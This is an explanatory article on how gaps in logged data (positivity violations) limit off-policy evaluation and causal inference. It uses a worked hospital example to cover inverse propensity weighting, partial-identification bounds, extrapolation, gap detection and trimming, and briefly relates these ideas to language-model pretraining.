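# How gaps in logged data shape what offline-trained systems learn and do

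## What is a gap in logged data?

Logged data, or a log, is a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes. A hospital's log shows each patient's condition, the treatment a doctor chose and whether the patient got better. A streaming service's log shows which songs it offered to each listener and whether the listener played them. Many automated systems are offline-trained, which means they learn from a log without taking any actions during training. This approach appeals to hospitals and companies because live experiments on patients or customers can be expensive and sometimes unethical.

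A log holds outcomes only for the actions somebody took. Where nobody tried an action, the log has a gap, with no direct evidence of where that action would have led. Statisticians call this a failure of positivity and have studied it largely in medicine. It also affects offline reinforcement learning (training a system to choose actions from a log of actions and rewards), software that advises courts and hospitals, and, in a looser sense, language models, which learn from text that people have already written. Some AI developers now also create gaps on purpose by removing dangerous material from the training data, hoping that the finished system will lack the corresponding ability.

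### A log of 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients for one disease. The doctors record each case as mild or severe, give drug A or drug B, and note who recovers.

| Patients | Got A | Recovered on A | Got B | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 mild | 400 | 280 (70%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| 200 severe | 0 | no data | 200 | 120 (60%) |

No patient with a severe case got drug A. That empty cell is a gap, which is a combination of situation and action that never or almost never appears in the log.

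Each patient contributes one record with a situation (mild or severe), an action (A or B) and an outcome (1 for recovery, 0 for none). *Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2025) uses the standard notation for such records, a list of triples (x, a, r), where x is the situation, a is the action and r is the outcome, usually called the "reward". The logging policy is the rule or habit, human or machine, that chose the actions. In this hospital, mild patients in effect get A or B by coin toss, and severe patients always get B. The propensity, written p(a | x), is the probability that the logging policy takes action a in situation x, so p(A | mild) is 0.5 and p(A | severe) is 0.

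The target policy is the rule we want to evaluate or learn, for instance "give everyone B". Its value is the average outcome it would produce. Coverage is how well the log represents the situations and actions the target policy would lead to.

### Positivity

Positivity, or overlap, is the condition that every action of interest has some chance of occurring in every situation of interest:

p(a | x) > 0 for every action a and every situation x of interest.

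The words "of interest" matter because the same log can be adequate for one policy and inadequate for another. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, distinguish strong overlap, which requires a non-zero propensity for every action, from weak overlap, which requires it only where the target policy might take the action. The hospital's log lacks strong overlap. It has weak overlap for "give everyone B" and for "A for mild patients, B for severe ones", but not for "give everyone A" or for a policy that gives A to even one severe patient in ten. The same limit applies to learning a new policy. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that the usual methods work only for actions that the logging policy has already explored sufficiently.

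Theorists often need a stricter version that keeps propensities away from zero, because the standard method of estimation divides by them. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) states it for a choice between treatment and no treatment: for some fixed ε above zero, every propensity must lie between ε and 1 − ε. The upper limit is needed because a propensity of 1 for one option means a propensity of 0 for the other. If doctors become half as likely to prescribe A with each extra year of a patient's age, the propensity never reaches zero, so plain positivity holds. But it eventually falls below any fixed ε, so the strict version fails.

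### Inverse propensity weighting

Of the 600 patients who got drug B, 440 recovered, or 73%. The recovery rate would be higher if every patient got drug B, because severe patients make up a third of the B group but only a fifth of all patients.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects the mix by weighting each record by one divided by its propensity. A mild patient had a 0.5 chance of getting B, so each mild patient on B counts twice, once for themselves and once for a mild patient who got A. Their 320 recoveries therefore count as 640. Severe patients were certain to get B, so each counts once, which adds 120 recoveries. The total is 760 recoveries among 1,000 patients, a value of 0.76. Calculating the value directly gives the same result, 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76.

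For a target policy that takes action a in situation x with probability q(a | x), the general formula is

estimated value = (1/N) × the sum over all N records of [q(a | x) / p(a | x)] × r.

The estimator works because an action with propensity p appears in the log a fraction p of the time and each appearance gets weight 1/p, so on average the two factors multiply to one. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the estimator to Horvitz and Thompson, who proposed it in 1952 for survey sampling, where some people are more likely than others to be sampled. The proof requires positivity, because the formula is meaningless where p is zero.

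In practice, the formula can fail without any visible sign. For "give everyone A", it doubles the 280 recoveries among mild patients, adds nothing for severe patients because none received A, and returns 560 out of 1,000, or 0.56. That would be correct only if no severe patient could recover on A. Douglas and colleagues calculate the error in general by multiplying, for each missing combination, the share of such situations, the target policy's probability of taking the action there, and the average outcome it would have had, then adding up the products. Here the error is 0.2 times the unknown recovery rate of severe patients on A. It doesn't depend on the number of records, so a million patients treated under the same habits would again yield 0.56, with a smaller margin of random error.

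A common variant of the method divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of patients. On this log it gives 560/800, or 0.70, which would be right if severe patients did as well on A as mild ones. So two respectable estimators differ by 14 percentage points, and the whole difference comes from what each implicitly assumes about 200 patients who never got the drug. (Without such an assumption the log supports only a range of values, since a recovery rate must lie between 0 and 1.)

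### Structural gaps, chance gaps and near-gaps

A structural gap exists because the action was never possible or never allowed. For example, a hospital rule might forbid drug A for severe patients because it is dangerous for them. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from stroke care, where patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke generally do not qualify for clot-dissolving drugs under current guidelines. Another ten years of records under the same guidelines would not fill this gap.

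A chance gap exists only because the sample is small. In another illustration from Churilov and colleagues, the patients whose clots surgeons removed include younger and older people but nobody between 70 and 73. People of that age could have had the operation, and a larger sample would probably include some.

The two kinds of gap look identical in the data. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) gives an example in which all 15 people in one group took a certain action. It may be that people of that type cannot go without the action, or that 1% of them do and the researchers were "unlucky" to miss them, although a sample of 15 would miss them about 86% of the time. The hospital's log has the same ambiguity. If its doctors gave A to one severe patient in a hundred, a run of 200 severe patients would still all get B about 13% of the time. Only background knowledge can decide between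 the two explanations, which for the hospital would mean asking the doctors.

More data helps close chance gaps, but Zivich and colleagues note that these gaps are certain to vanish only as the sample grows without limit. They also note that extra records do not solve the problem at all when the situation includes a continuous measurement such as exact age or body mass index. Hardly any two patients then share exactly the same situation, so some kind of statistical model has to connect similar cases.

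Some cases fall in between. Doctors do not knowingly give penicillin to people with a penicillin allergy, but mistakes happen, so the propensity is slightly above zero. Zivich and colleagues still count this as a structural violation, which seems sensible. A huge log would eventually contain such patients, but they would have been treated by mistake, and it's not clear that anyone needs an estimate of penicillin's effect on them.

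A near-gap is a combination whose propensity is above zero but so small that the log holds only a few examples. Positivity formally holds, but the estimate is still close to useless. Suppose one of the 200 severe patients had received drug A. With a propensity of 1/200, that patient counts 200 times. The estimated value of giving everyone A is 0.76 if the patient recovered, the same as for drug B, and 0.56 if not, so one patient's outcome changes the estimate by 20 percentage points.

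No formula avoids this problem without a tradeoff. Bonvini and colleagues cite a theorem that sets a lower limit on the variance of any well-behaved estimator of a treatment's average effect, and that limit contains one divided by the propensity. Simple regression can make the estimates look steadier, but only by extrapolation, which means predicting outcomes inside the gap from records outside it. This reduces random error but may introduce systematic error. Analysts may also drop the poorly covered cases, which is called trimming, but the answer then no longer applies to everyone. More data helps with a near-gap, but slowly. If one in 200 severe patients gets drug A, it takes 20,000 severe patients to see 100 of them on the drug.

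A log with no gaps in the strict sense can still cover the target policy very thinly, so positivity is only a minimum requirement. Douglas and colleagues showed this by simulating a service with 10,000 items to recommend and a target policy that spreads its recommendations evenly over each user's ten best. One logging policy picked uniformly from all 10,000 items, which satisfies positivity for any target policy. The other picked only from the ten items that looked best according to a noisy estimate. With 1,000 records, the narrow policy gave estimates as accurate as the uniform policy did with 100,000. This is because under uniform logging only one record in a thousand, on average, involves an item the target policy would choose, and that record carries a weight of 1,000, so a log of 1,000 records often yields an estimate of exactly 0 or exactly 1.

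### Hidden causes are a different problem

A log can be misleading even when every cell is filled. Suppose the doctors noticed which mild patients were frail, never recorded it, and tended to give those patients drug A. Some of the difference between 70% and 80% would then be due to frailty, not the drugs. Frailty is an unmeasured confounder, an unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome. Statisticians call the assumption that no such cause exists exchangeability.

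A gap exists when the relevant records are missing. This differs from a hidden cause, where the records exist but the people being compared are unlike each other, so collecting more records makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Gaps are also easier to detect. Watson, Glass and Petito (2025), in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, point out that an analyst can partly check positivity, which a gap violates, by looking for cells with few or no records, but nobody can test exchangeability, which a hidden cause violates, from the data alone.

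Fixing one of these problems tends to worsen the other. Recording frailty, age, weight and fifty other traits makes a hidden cause less likely, but it also splits the patients into smaller groups, and more of those groups have nobody on one of the drugs. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that strict positivity becomes a strong requirement as the number of traits grows. In several cases, it can hold only if the treated and untreated groups have nearly the same averages across those traits, which is seldom true when doctors chose the treatments for a reason. The hospital example avoids this tradeoff by assuming that severity was the only thing that influenced both the choice of drug and the chance of recovery.

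### A text corpus as a log

Language models learn from a corpus, a very large collection of text that fits much of the same description. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) sets out the correspondence. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The model is a policy because it gives every possible next token a probability, and the people who wrote the corpus supplied the logging policy. Pretraining, the first long training on the corpus, adjusts the model to make the writers' actual next words as probable as possible. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat this as equivalent to behaviour cloning, a technique used in robotics in which a machine copies what a demonstrator did in each situation.

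Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that a model trained to predict the next token inherits the coverage of its corpus, and that there is little hope of good coverage on a task the corpus does not reasonably cover. Their simplest case, which illustrates a chance gap, has only two possible responses, one of them rare. If the rare response occurs once in a million times, a sample of a million examples misses it about 37% of the time, and the model that best fits such a sample gives it a probability of exactly zero. Real language models give every token some probability, and how much a rare continuation gets depends on what the model has learned from similar text. They have to work this way because almost any long passage has never occurred before.

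Unlike a log of situations, actions and outcomes, a text corpus has no outcomes. It shows what people wrote next, without a score for how well it served. Pang and He (2020) faced this problem in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, where they treated text generation as offline reinforcement learning. They had to construct rewards themselves, and the most obvious of their versions gives 1 to any sequence in the training data and 0 to everything else. That rule assumes that whatever the corpus lacks is worthless, which the data doesn't establish. They also didn't know the propensities of the people who wrote the text, so they treated every training example as equally likely. A plain corpus therefore lacks both the propensities and the outcomes that inverse propensity weighting needs.

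Suppose a language model were pretrained on the hospital's records. In those records, "severe case, drug given:" is always followed by "B", so the model would learn to write "B" there, whether or not drug A would have cured more of the patients. The notes might also mention who recovered, but pretraining would treat "the patient recovered" as more text to predict, not as a score for the drug.

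## What can the data say about an action that was never tried?

No method can determine from the hospital's log alone whether drug A would have helped the severe patients, because the doctors gave all of them drug B. In one possible world, 90% of severe patients would recover on A, making it much better than B for them. In another, only 10% would, making it much worse. If everything else is the same, both worlds produce the same log, so an analyst could not tell them apart even with a billion records.

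Statisticians call a quantity identified if an unlimited log would determine its value. In this hospital, the value of "give everyone B" is identified but the value of "give everyone A" is not. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with formalizing the distinction in 1949, when he separated errors due to a finite sample from errors that would remain with an infinite one. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) emphasizes that only a different and better kind of data can ease an identification problem. Here, that means records of severe patients who got A.

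Even when the data and the assumptions don't fix a single value for a quantity, they may still narrow it to a range. The quantity is then partially identified.

### Worst-case bounds

Let s be the unknown share of severe patients who would recover on A. The value of giving everyone A is then

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × s = 0.56 + 0.2s.

Since s must lie between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0.56 and 0.76. These are called worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, who began developing them in 1989. The lower bound is the value if every missing outcome is the lowest possible, and the upper bound is the value if every missing outcome is the highest possible. The width of the range is therefore the share of cases in which the target policy would take an untried action, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest possible outcomes.

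Molinari gives a short proof that nobody can narrow this range without a further assumption. The true value is at the lower end if no severe patient would recover on A and at the upper end if all of them would, and the log is consistent with both cases and everything in between.

Even so, the bounds show that giving everyone A can't beat giving everyone B, which is worth 0.76. The two would tie only if every severe patient recovered on A. Giving B to mild patients and A to severe ones is worth 0.64 + 0.2s, which could be anything from 0.64 to 0.84, so the bounds don't show whether this mixed policy is better or worse than giving everyone B.

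Both of the earlier weighted estimates for "give everyone A" lie within its bounds, and the lower one, 0.56, equals the lower bound. The higher one, 0.70, depends on a version of the assumption that data are "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. Manski argues that this assumption is common but rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment.

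Worst-case bounds on an average need an outcome with a known minimum and maximum. If the hospital measured the cost of treatment, which has no ceiling, the average cost of an untried treatment would have no upper bound. Molinari shows that the median can still have useful bounds, as long as more than half of the outcomes are recorded.

The bounds above also depend on the earlier assumption that only severity influenced both the choice of drug and recovery. *A First Course in Causal Inference* covers the case without this assumption. The log then can't determine how any of the 600 patients who got B would have done on A, so the value of giving everyone A could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.88, and the difference between giving everyone A and giving everyone B could be anywhere from −56 to +44 percentage points. The textbook notes that such ranges often include zero, which makes them uninteresting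 in practice.

The statistician William Cochran had a similar complaint. In the 1950s he helped propose a related worst-case analysis for surveys with missing answers, but he later judged the results too wide to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects what the data and the credible assumptions support, and that people who disagree about stronger assumptions can at least agree on the range. This seems right, but a hospital still has to choose a drug, and a wide range may not show which one is better.

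### Assumptions decide

The table compares the mixed policy with giving everyone B, which is worth 0.76, under four assumptions about severe patients on drug A.

| Assumption | Severe patients who would recover on A | Value of the mixed policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0.64 to 0.84 | Unknown |
| They do no better than mild patients on A | 0% to 70% | 0.64 to 0.78 | Unknown |
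| Severity costs 20 points, as it does on B | 50% | 0.74 | B for everyone |
| They are within 5 points of mild patients on A | 65% to 75% | 0.77 to 0.79 | Mixed policy |

The records are the same in every row. The third and fourth assumptions lead to opposite decisions, and no record in the log counts against either. The third has some indirect support, because the drug with evidence did 20 points worse in severe cases. The fourth would make sense if A worked by a mechanism that severity hardly affects. Choosing between them requires knowledge of the drugs.

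It helps to ask what would change the decision. The mixed policy is better if more than 60% of severe patients would recover on A, that is, if severity lowers the recovery rate on that drug by less than 10 percentage points. A doctor may find it easier to judge whether the drop is that small than to guess the recovery rate itself.

Even a simple assumption can be read in more than one way. "Severity has the same effect on both drugs" might mean that severity subtracts 20 points from the recovery rate on each, which would give 50% on drug A. But on drug B, severity also multiplies the recovery rate by three quarters and doubles the failure rate. Applying the first of these to A would give a recovery rate of 52.5%, and applying the second would give 40%. B is better for everyone under all three readings, but with slightly different numbers, the better drug could depend on the reading.

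Manski summarizes the general point as "assumptions + data → conclusions". Under his Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. He uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for filling a gap in the data with an assumption that nobody can defend. He also objects to picking the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, because he knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

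A hospital that accepts neither of the decisive assumptions can still choose sensibly. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best policy is smallest. Giving everyone B falls short by at most 0.08, which happens if every severe patient would have recovered on A. The mixed policy falls short by at most 0.12, which happens if none would. Giving everyone B is therefore the better of the two under this rule. Giving A to a random 40% of severe patients is better than either, with a largest shortfall of about 0.05, and it would also begin to supply the missing data. But this random assignment would be unacceptable if the doctors avoid A because they have good reason to think it dangerous for these patients.

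### Models agree on the data and disagree outside it

In practice, analysts often fit a statistical model and let it fill the gap. Suppose the hospital scores severity from 0 to 10 and gives drug A only to patients who score 4 or less. Here are two models of recovery on A, where x is the score:

- a straight line, 0.80 − 0.05x
- a gentle curve, 0.79 − 0.03x − 0.005x²

Between scores 0 and 4, the line and the curve never differ by more than one percentage point, so telling them apart would take thousands of patients. At a score of 8, the line predicts that 40% of patients recover, while the curve predicts 23%.

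King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, call this model dependence and measure it by the distance between the predictions of two models that fit the data about equally well. In their example, a model that predicts $1,000 more annual income from one more year of education also predicts $50,000 more from 50 more years, and the calculation includes no check that would identify the second prediction as absurd. Confidence intervals usually widen away from the data, but they are calculated on the assumption that the model is correct. If the true relationship is curved, it can fall well outside even the wide interval around a straight line.

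King and Zeng also prove that the room for disagreement grows with distance. Suppose two models, g₁ and g₂, agree at a well-covered point x*, and their predictions can change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance. Then at any other point x,

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − x*|.

Each model's prediction can differ from the shared prediction by at most its own L times the distance, so the two models can differ from each other by at most the sum of those amounts. This is a ceiling and doesn't show that the models must disagree. Between scores 4 and 8, the line changes by 5 points per unit and the curve by at most 11, so the ceiling is about 64 points, while the actual disagreement is 17. The result also applies only to models without sudden jumps. Searching for a better model doesn't help, because the gap has no records to compare the candidates against.

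King and Zeng test whether a question goes too far from the data by checking whether it falls inside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the records. For a single measurement, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. They applied the test to a dataset that political scientists had used to study democracy. The question of what would have happened if Poland had become an autocracy in 1990 falls inside the hull, because the data include autocracies that resembled Poland in other ways, but the same question about Canada in 1996 falls outside.

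They then switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, which gave 5,814 hypothetical cases, each for one country in one year. Only 28% of these fell inside the hull, and only about 18% of the autocracies turned into full democracies did. This suggests that much of the research on the effects of democracy, whatever outcome it studied, depended on the choice of model for most of its cases.

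The hull test can miss problems, because a point inside the hull may still have no records nearby. King and Zeng therefore also count how much of the data is close to each hypothetical case. The test can also be too strict. In 2008, two critics, Sambanis and Michaelides, proposed alternative measures that rely on further assumptions. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, accepted that their own tests may be too conservative if those assumptions hold, but replied that researchers usually can't be certain of such assumptions and that observational data can't test them.

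### Smoothness bounds

Researchers can respond to a gap by dropping the poorly covered cases, but that changes the question the study answers. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) argue that researchers may prefer to keep the original question and accept some extra modelling assumptions, especially when a study is meant to inform policy. Several recent methods take this approach and make the added assumption explicit, so that readers can vary or reject it.

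Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that an action has similar average outcomes in similar situations, with a difference of at most L per unit of distance between the situations. They split a target policy's value into the part that the log covers, which they estimate with inverse propensity weighting, and the part in the gap, which they bound. For each case in the gap, they take every covered case's estimated outcome and subtract L times the distance between the two cases. The highest result is the lower bound. For the upper bound, they add instead of subtracting and take the lowest result. As L grows, the range widens until it matches the worst-case bounds.

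In the severity example, suppose 60% of patients recover on A at a score of 4, and L is 5 percentage points per unit of score. Then between 40% and 80% would recover on A at a score of 8. If L is 10 percentage points, the range is 20% to 100%.

L is hard to choose because the log gives only a minimum for it, the steepest change among the covered cases, and outcomes may change faster inside the gap. Suppose the curve from the earlier example is correct. Its steepest slope up to a score of 4 is 7 points per unit. Using that slope as L gives a lower bound of 31% at a score of 8, which is wrong because the true rate there is 23%.

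Khan and colleagues found a version of this problem on a classification dataset about yeast. The action was to choose one of four labels, the outcome was whether the label was right, and the logging policy never chose labels that looked unlikely. With 10,000 records, setting L to 1 almost always failed the check, and the method returned no range, because outcomes changed faster than that even in the covered cases. With 1,000 records, the same setting passed the check in 79% of trials, but the range contained the true value (give or take 0.01) in only 41%. Worst-case bounds contained it in 75% of trials at that sample size. With L set to 3 and 10,000 records, the range contained the true value in 97% of trials.

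On records of which news articles Yahoo showed visitors and which they clicked, setting L to 1 made the ranges 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case bounds. Khan and colleagues advise against committing to one value of L in advance and suggest working backwards from the decision, as with the 10-point threshold in the hospital. For example, a website that wanted a click rate of at least 4.5% could safely adopt one of the policies they studied as long as L was no more than 0.5. Its staff could then debate whether that limit was plausible.

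The method is of little use when situations have very many measurements, because most cases are then far apart and the range becomes wide. It also works poorly with categories such as "mild" and "severe", which have no natural distance between them. In the original hospital example, setting a limit on L therefore amounts to guessing directly how much their recovery rates differ.

Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, extend the idea to policies that shift everyone's existing treatment, such as cutting each person's exposure to several pesticides by 20%. Such a shift easily creates combinations that nobody in the data had, because exposures tend to rise and fall together. Five of the seven pesticide classes they studied had a correlation above 0.8 with another class. For each poorly covered combination, they find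 the nearest well-covered one and allow the two outcomes to differ by at most L times the distance between the combinations.

Koo and colleagues applied this to a study of pesticides and high blood pressure in mothers. Methods that assume positivity had suggested protective associations, but these did not hold up once they allowed even modest variation in the outcome outside the well-covered region. Their method shares the problem of choosing L. It also needs some well-covered records in every category of person, because it never compares people across categories. Its statistical guarantees assume the well-covered region is known, but in practice analysts have to estimate it.

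### Penalties and priors

Extrapolation can also be seen in the weights that a method gives to the records. The assumption that severity costs the same on both drugs estimates the recovery of severe patients on A as

0.70 (mild on A) + 0.60 (severe on B) − 0.80 (mild on B) = 0.50.

Patients with mild illness who took B get a negative weight, so their recoveries lower the estimate. A linear regression with one term for the drug and one for severity does this calculation automatically. Inverse propensity weighting never uses negative weights, so it can't extrapolate this way, but the weighted patients may not resemble the group of interest.

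In *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026) allow negative weights but penalize them. They show that the total error is at most the sum of three parts: the error from the remaining mismatch between the weighted records and the target group, the error from the model being wrong, and the error from random noise. A heavier penalty reduces the second part but tends to increase the first. Analysts can also vary the penalty to see how much an answer depends on the model.

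Their error limit depends on the assumption that the average outcome changes by at most a fixed multiple of some power of the distance, which is a looser version of the assumption that Khan and colleagues make. Again, the logged data can't be used to confirm that this assumption holds inside the gap. A heavy penalty doesn't solve the problem of a complete gap either, because no set of positive weights can make a group of mild patients match a group of severe ones.

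A Gaussian process is a way of putting probabilities on whole curves, so that nearby situations probably have similar outcomes and distant ones tell us little about each other. Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, use one to make uncertainty grow where treated and untreated patients don't overlap. In their simplest case there is one treated and one untreated patient, and the variance of the estimated treatment effect for the untreated one is

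η² × [1 − η²/(σ² + η²) × exp(−(d/l)²)].

Here d is the difference between the two patients, l is the distance over which effects stay similar, η² is the variance the analyst expects in treatment effects before seeing any data (the prior variance), and σ² is the noise variance. When the patients are alike, the treated patient's outcome reduces the uncertainty. As d grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and the variance rises back toward η².

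The estimate also returns to the prior, which Zhu and colleagues center on no treatment effect. In the hospital, such a prior would pull the estimate for severe patients on A toward the 60% who recover on B, so giving everyone B would look about as good as the mixed policy. That may be a reasonable default, but it comes from the prior rather than the data. The estimated uncertainty can also be too small, because it never exceeds η², and both η and l are learned mostly from the covered cases.

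Zhu and colleagues intend their method for chance gaps, where the missing patients are probably similar to those on record. Structural gaps are harder for any method that relies on smoothness. If doctors never give A to patients above a certain severity because the drug becomes toxic there, recovery may drop suddenly just where the records stop.

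## How do statisticians find gaps, and what does trimming them away cost?

The hospital's log records only one trait and two drugs, so an analyst can find gaps by looking at a table. With fifty yes-or-no traits, there are far more possible combinations than patients, so nearly every cell is empty and counting empty cells doesn't help. Statisticians instead fit a model that estimates each patient's propensity from all the traits together, then look for propensities close to 0 or 1.

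### Plots and effective sample size

Statisticians usually start by plotting two histograms of the estimated propensity for drug A, one for the patients who got A and one for those who got B. In the hospital, the histogram for A has a single bar at 0.5. The histogram for B has a bar at 0.5 and another at 0 for the severe cases, none of whom got A.

The plot is only as reliable as the model behind it. If the analyst left out severity, the model would give every patient a propensity of 0.4, since 400 of the 1,000 patients got A. The two histograms would then match perfectly, and the plot wouldn't show the gap.

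Another check looks at the weights. When a few records have very large weights, a big log can contain little usable information. The effective sample size, usually credited to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give an average as precise as the weighted average, assuming all outcomes are about equally noisy. If 99 records have weight 1 and one record has weight 50, the effective sample size is 149² / (99 + 2,500), or about 8.5. That one record carries about a third of the total weight, so the average depends largely on its outcome.

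The effective sample size can look excellent even when a whole group of patients never received the drug, because missing records have no weights. To estimate the value of giving everyone drug A, the hospital has 400 mild patients who received it, each with a weight of 2, so the effective sample size is 400. None of the 200 severe patients received A. If the doctors had given it to two of them, each would have a propensity of 0.01 and a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would fall to 46, even though the log would contain more information about A. A simpler way to catch the complete gap is to add up the weights, which should roughly equal the number of patients. In the original log, they add up to 800 instead of 1,000.

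### A formal test

Two analysts reading the same histogram may disagree about whether a thin tail is a problem. *Testing Limited Overlap* (Ma, Sasaki and Wang, 2022) offers a formal test. The test assumes that overlap is poor, and a dataset passes only if it provides enough evidence to reject that assumption. A small sample therefore can't pass merely because it contains too little evidence of poor overlap.

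"Poor" here means that the average of one divided by the propensity is infinite. The variance of inverse propensity weighting depends on that average, so the usual confidence intervals may be wrong even though every propensity is above zero. The average is infinite, for example, when propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test uses only the most extreme propensities in the sample and measures how far the largest weights exceed the next largest.

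Ma and colleagues tried the test on two well-known datasets. One combines 185 people from an American job-training program of the 1970s with 2,490 people from a national household survey. The test was reassuring about propensities near 1 but not near 0, which fits the fact that many people in the survey were very unlikely to enroll. An analyst could still hope to estimate the training's effect on the trainees, because that requires only that the comparison group include people like them. Estimating the effect it would have had on everyone is much harder.

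The other dataset covers 5,735 hospital patients, some of whom received a heart catheter. Their estimated propensities ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so earlier researchers dropped the extreme cases. But nearly every version of the test was reassuring, so standard methods were probably adequate without dropping anyone. The test's main weakness is that it needs accurate estimates of the most extreme propensities, which are hard to check because so few patients with those values got the rarer treatment.

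### Describing a gap in words

A histogram can show that 200 patients have no counterparts, but not who they are. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart, 2021) describes them using a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple questions. The method divides the estimated propensities into 100 bins and looks for bins that contain people from only one group. It then tests whether chance could explain each of these gaps, correcting for running many tests at once. Finally, it fits a tree that separates the cases without counterparts from the rest and turns the branches into statements such as "age is greater than 70".

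They demonstrated the method on records of a software company's marketing emails. They removed from the emailed group everyone whose profile was between 1,500 and 1,800 days old and who had received their last email less than 50 days earlier, and the method recovered this rule. The result is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one gap, which they had made themselves with sharp edges that suit a decision tree. Real structural gaps often have such edges because they come from business rules, regulations or medical guidelines. A gap that results from many small influences would be harder to describe.

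A plain description is useful because a doctor or manager can act on it. They may recognize the rule that caused the gap, decide that the analysis doesn't apply to those people, or collect new data about them. (Few published medical studies report checks of this kind.)

### Why more traits mean more gaps

As noted earlier, recording more traits makes hidden causes less likely but gaps more likely. D'Amour and colleagues, in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, put numbers on this tension. Suppose strict positivity holds with a limit of ε, half of the patients get each drug, and the log records k unrelated traits, each in standard deviations. Then the difference between the two groups' averages, itself averaged over all the traits, can be at most

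√(1/(ε(1 − ε)) − 4) / √k.

If ε is 0.1, the groups can differ by at most 2.67/√k standard deviations per trait on average, where k is the number of traits. This limit is about 0.27 with 100 traits and falls to 0.027 with 10,000. The smaller difference is close to what a randomized experiment would produce.

The reason is that each informative trait makes it easier to guess which drug a patient got. If every propensity lies between 0.1 and 0.9, nobody can guess with more than 90% accuracy, because each patient had at least a 10% chance of getting the other drug. Now imagine 100 unrelated traits that follow bell curves, each differing by 0.3 standard deviations between patients on the two drugs. Accuracy rises from 56% with one trait to 93% with all 100, so some propensities must lie outside that range.

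The same reasoning limits how many patients can remain after trimming. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of patients with propensities between a cutoff and one minus the cutoff is at most the error rate of the best possible guess divided by the cutoff. In the example with 100 traits, the error rate is about 6.7%, so a cutoff of 0.1 keeps at most 67% of patients. The actual share is about 21%. If the best guess were right 99% of the time, the same cutoff would keep at most 10%.

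Strongly correlated traits do less harm, because fifty blood tests that rise and fall together carry little more information than one. Strict positivity can still hold if the doctors based their choices on only a few of the recorded traits. But an analyst who relies on this must believe that those few traits account for every common cause of treatment and recovery.

It may also help to leave out traits that affect the choice of drug but not recovery, such as which doctor was on duty. *A First Course in Causal Inference* discusses a related option for cases where recovery depends on the traits only through a simple summary, such as an overall risk score. Positivity then has to hold only for that summary, but the analyst has to make another assumption, about how outcomes arise.

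This result implies that gaps will be common in logs that describe each situation in great detail, such as a recommendation service's browsing histories, if the logging policy made good use of that detail. The policy's actions will then be highly predictable. More records of the same kind won't fix this, because the result concerns the whole population and doesn't depend on sample size.

Deliberate randomization prevents these gaps. If a website chooses between two layouts by coin toss for a random 20% of its visitors, every visitor has a probability, or propensity, of at least 0.1 of seeing each layout, however much the website knows about them.

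### Trimming

The most direct remedy is to drop the cases with extreme propensities. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, worked out when this makes an estimate more precise. Let p be a patient's propensity for drug A. The variance of the estimated average difference between the drugs is approximately

σ² × (average of 1/(p(1 − p))) / n,

where n is the number of patients and σ² is the variance of the outcomes, which they assume is the same for everyone. Dropping a patient makes n smaller, which increases the variance. But if that patient's value of 1/(p(1 − p)) is high, dropping them also lowers the average, which reduces the variance. Crump and colleagues show that it's best to drop the patients whose value is more than twice the average among those who remain.

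In the version of the log where two severe patients got A, the value is 4 for mild patients and 101 for severe ones, so the severe patients should be trimmed. This removes a fifth of the patients but reduces the variance by a factor of almost five.

The ideal cutoff depends on how the propensities are distributed, but Crump and colleagues found that simply keeping everyone with a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9 gave a variance at most 4% above the lowest possible across the distributions they compared. Outcomes play no part in this rule, so an analyst can't use it to discard patients whose results are inconvenient.

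Trimming the hospital data leaves only the 800 mild patients, among whom drug B is better by 10 percentage points (80% against 70%). Trimming introduces no bias within that group, but applying the result to all 1,000 patients would require assuming that severity doesn't affect B's advantage, which is extrapolation again.

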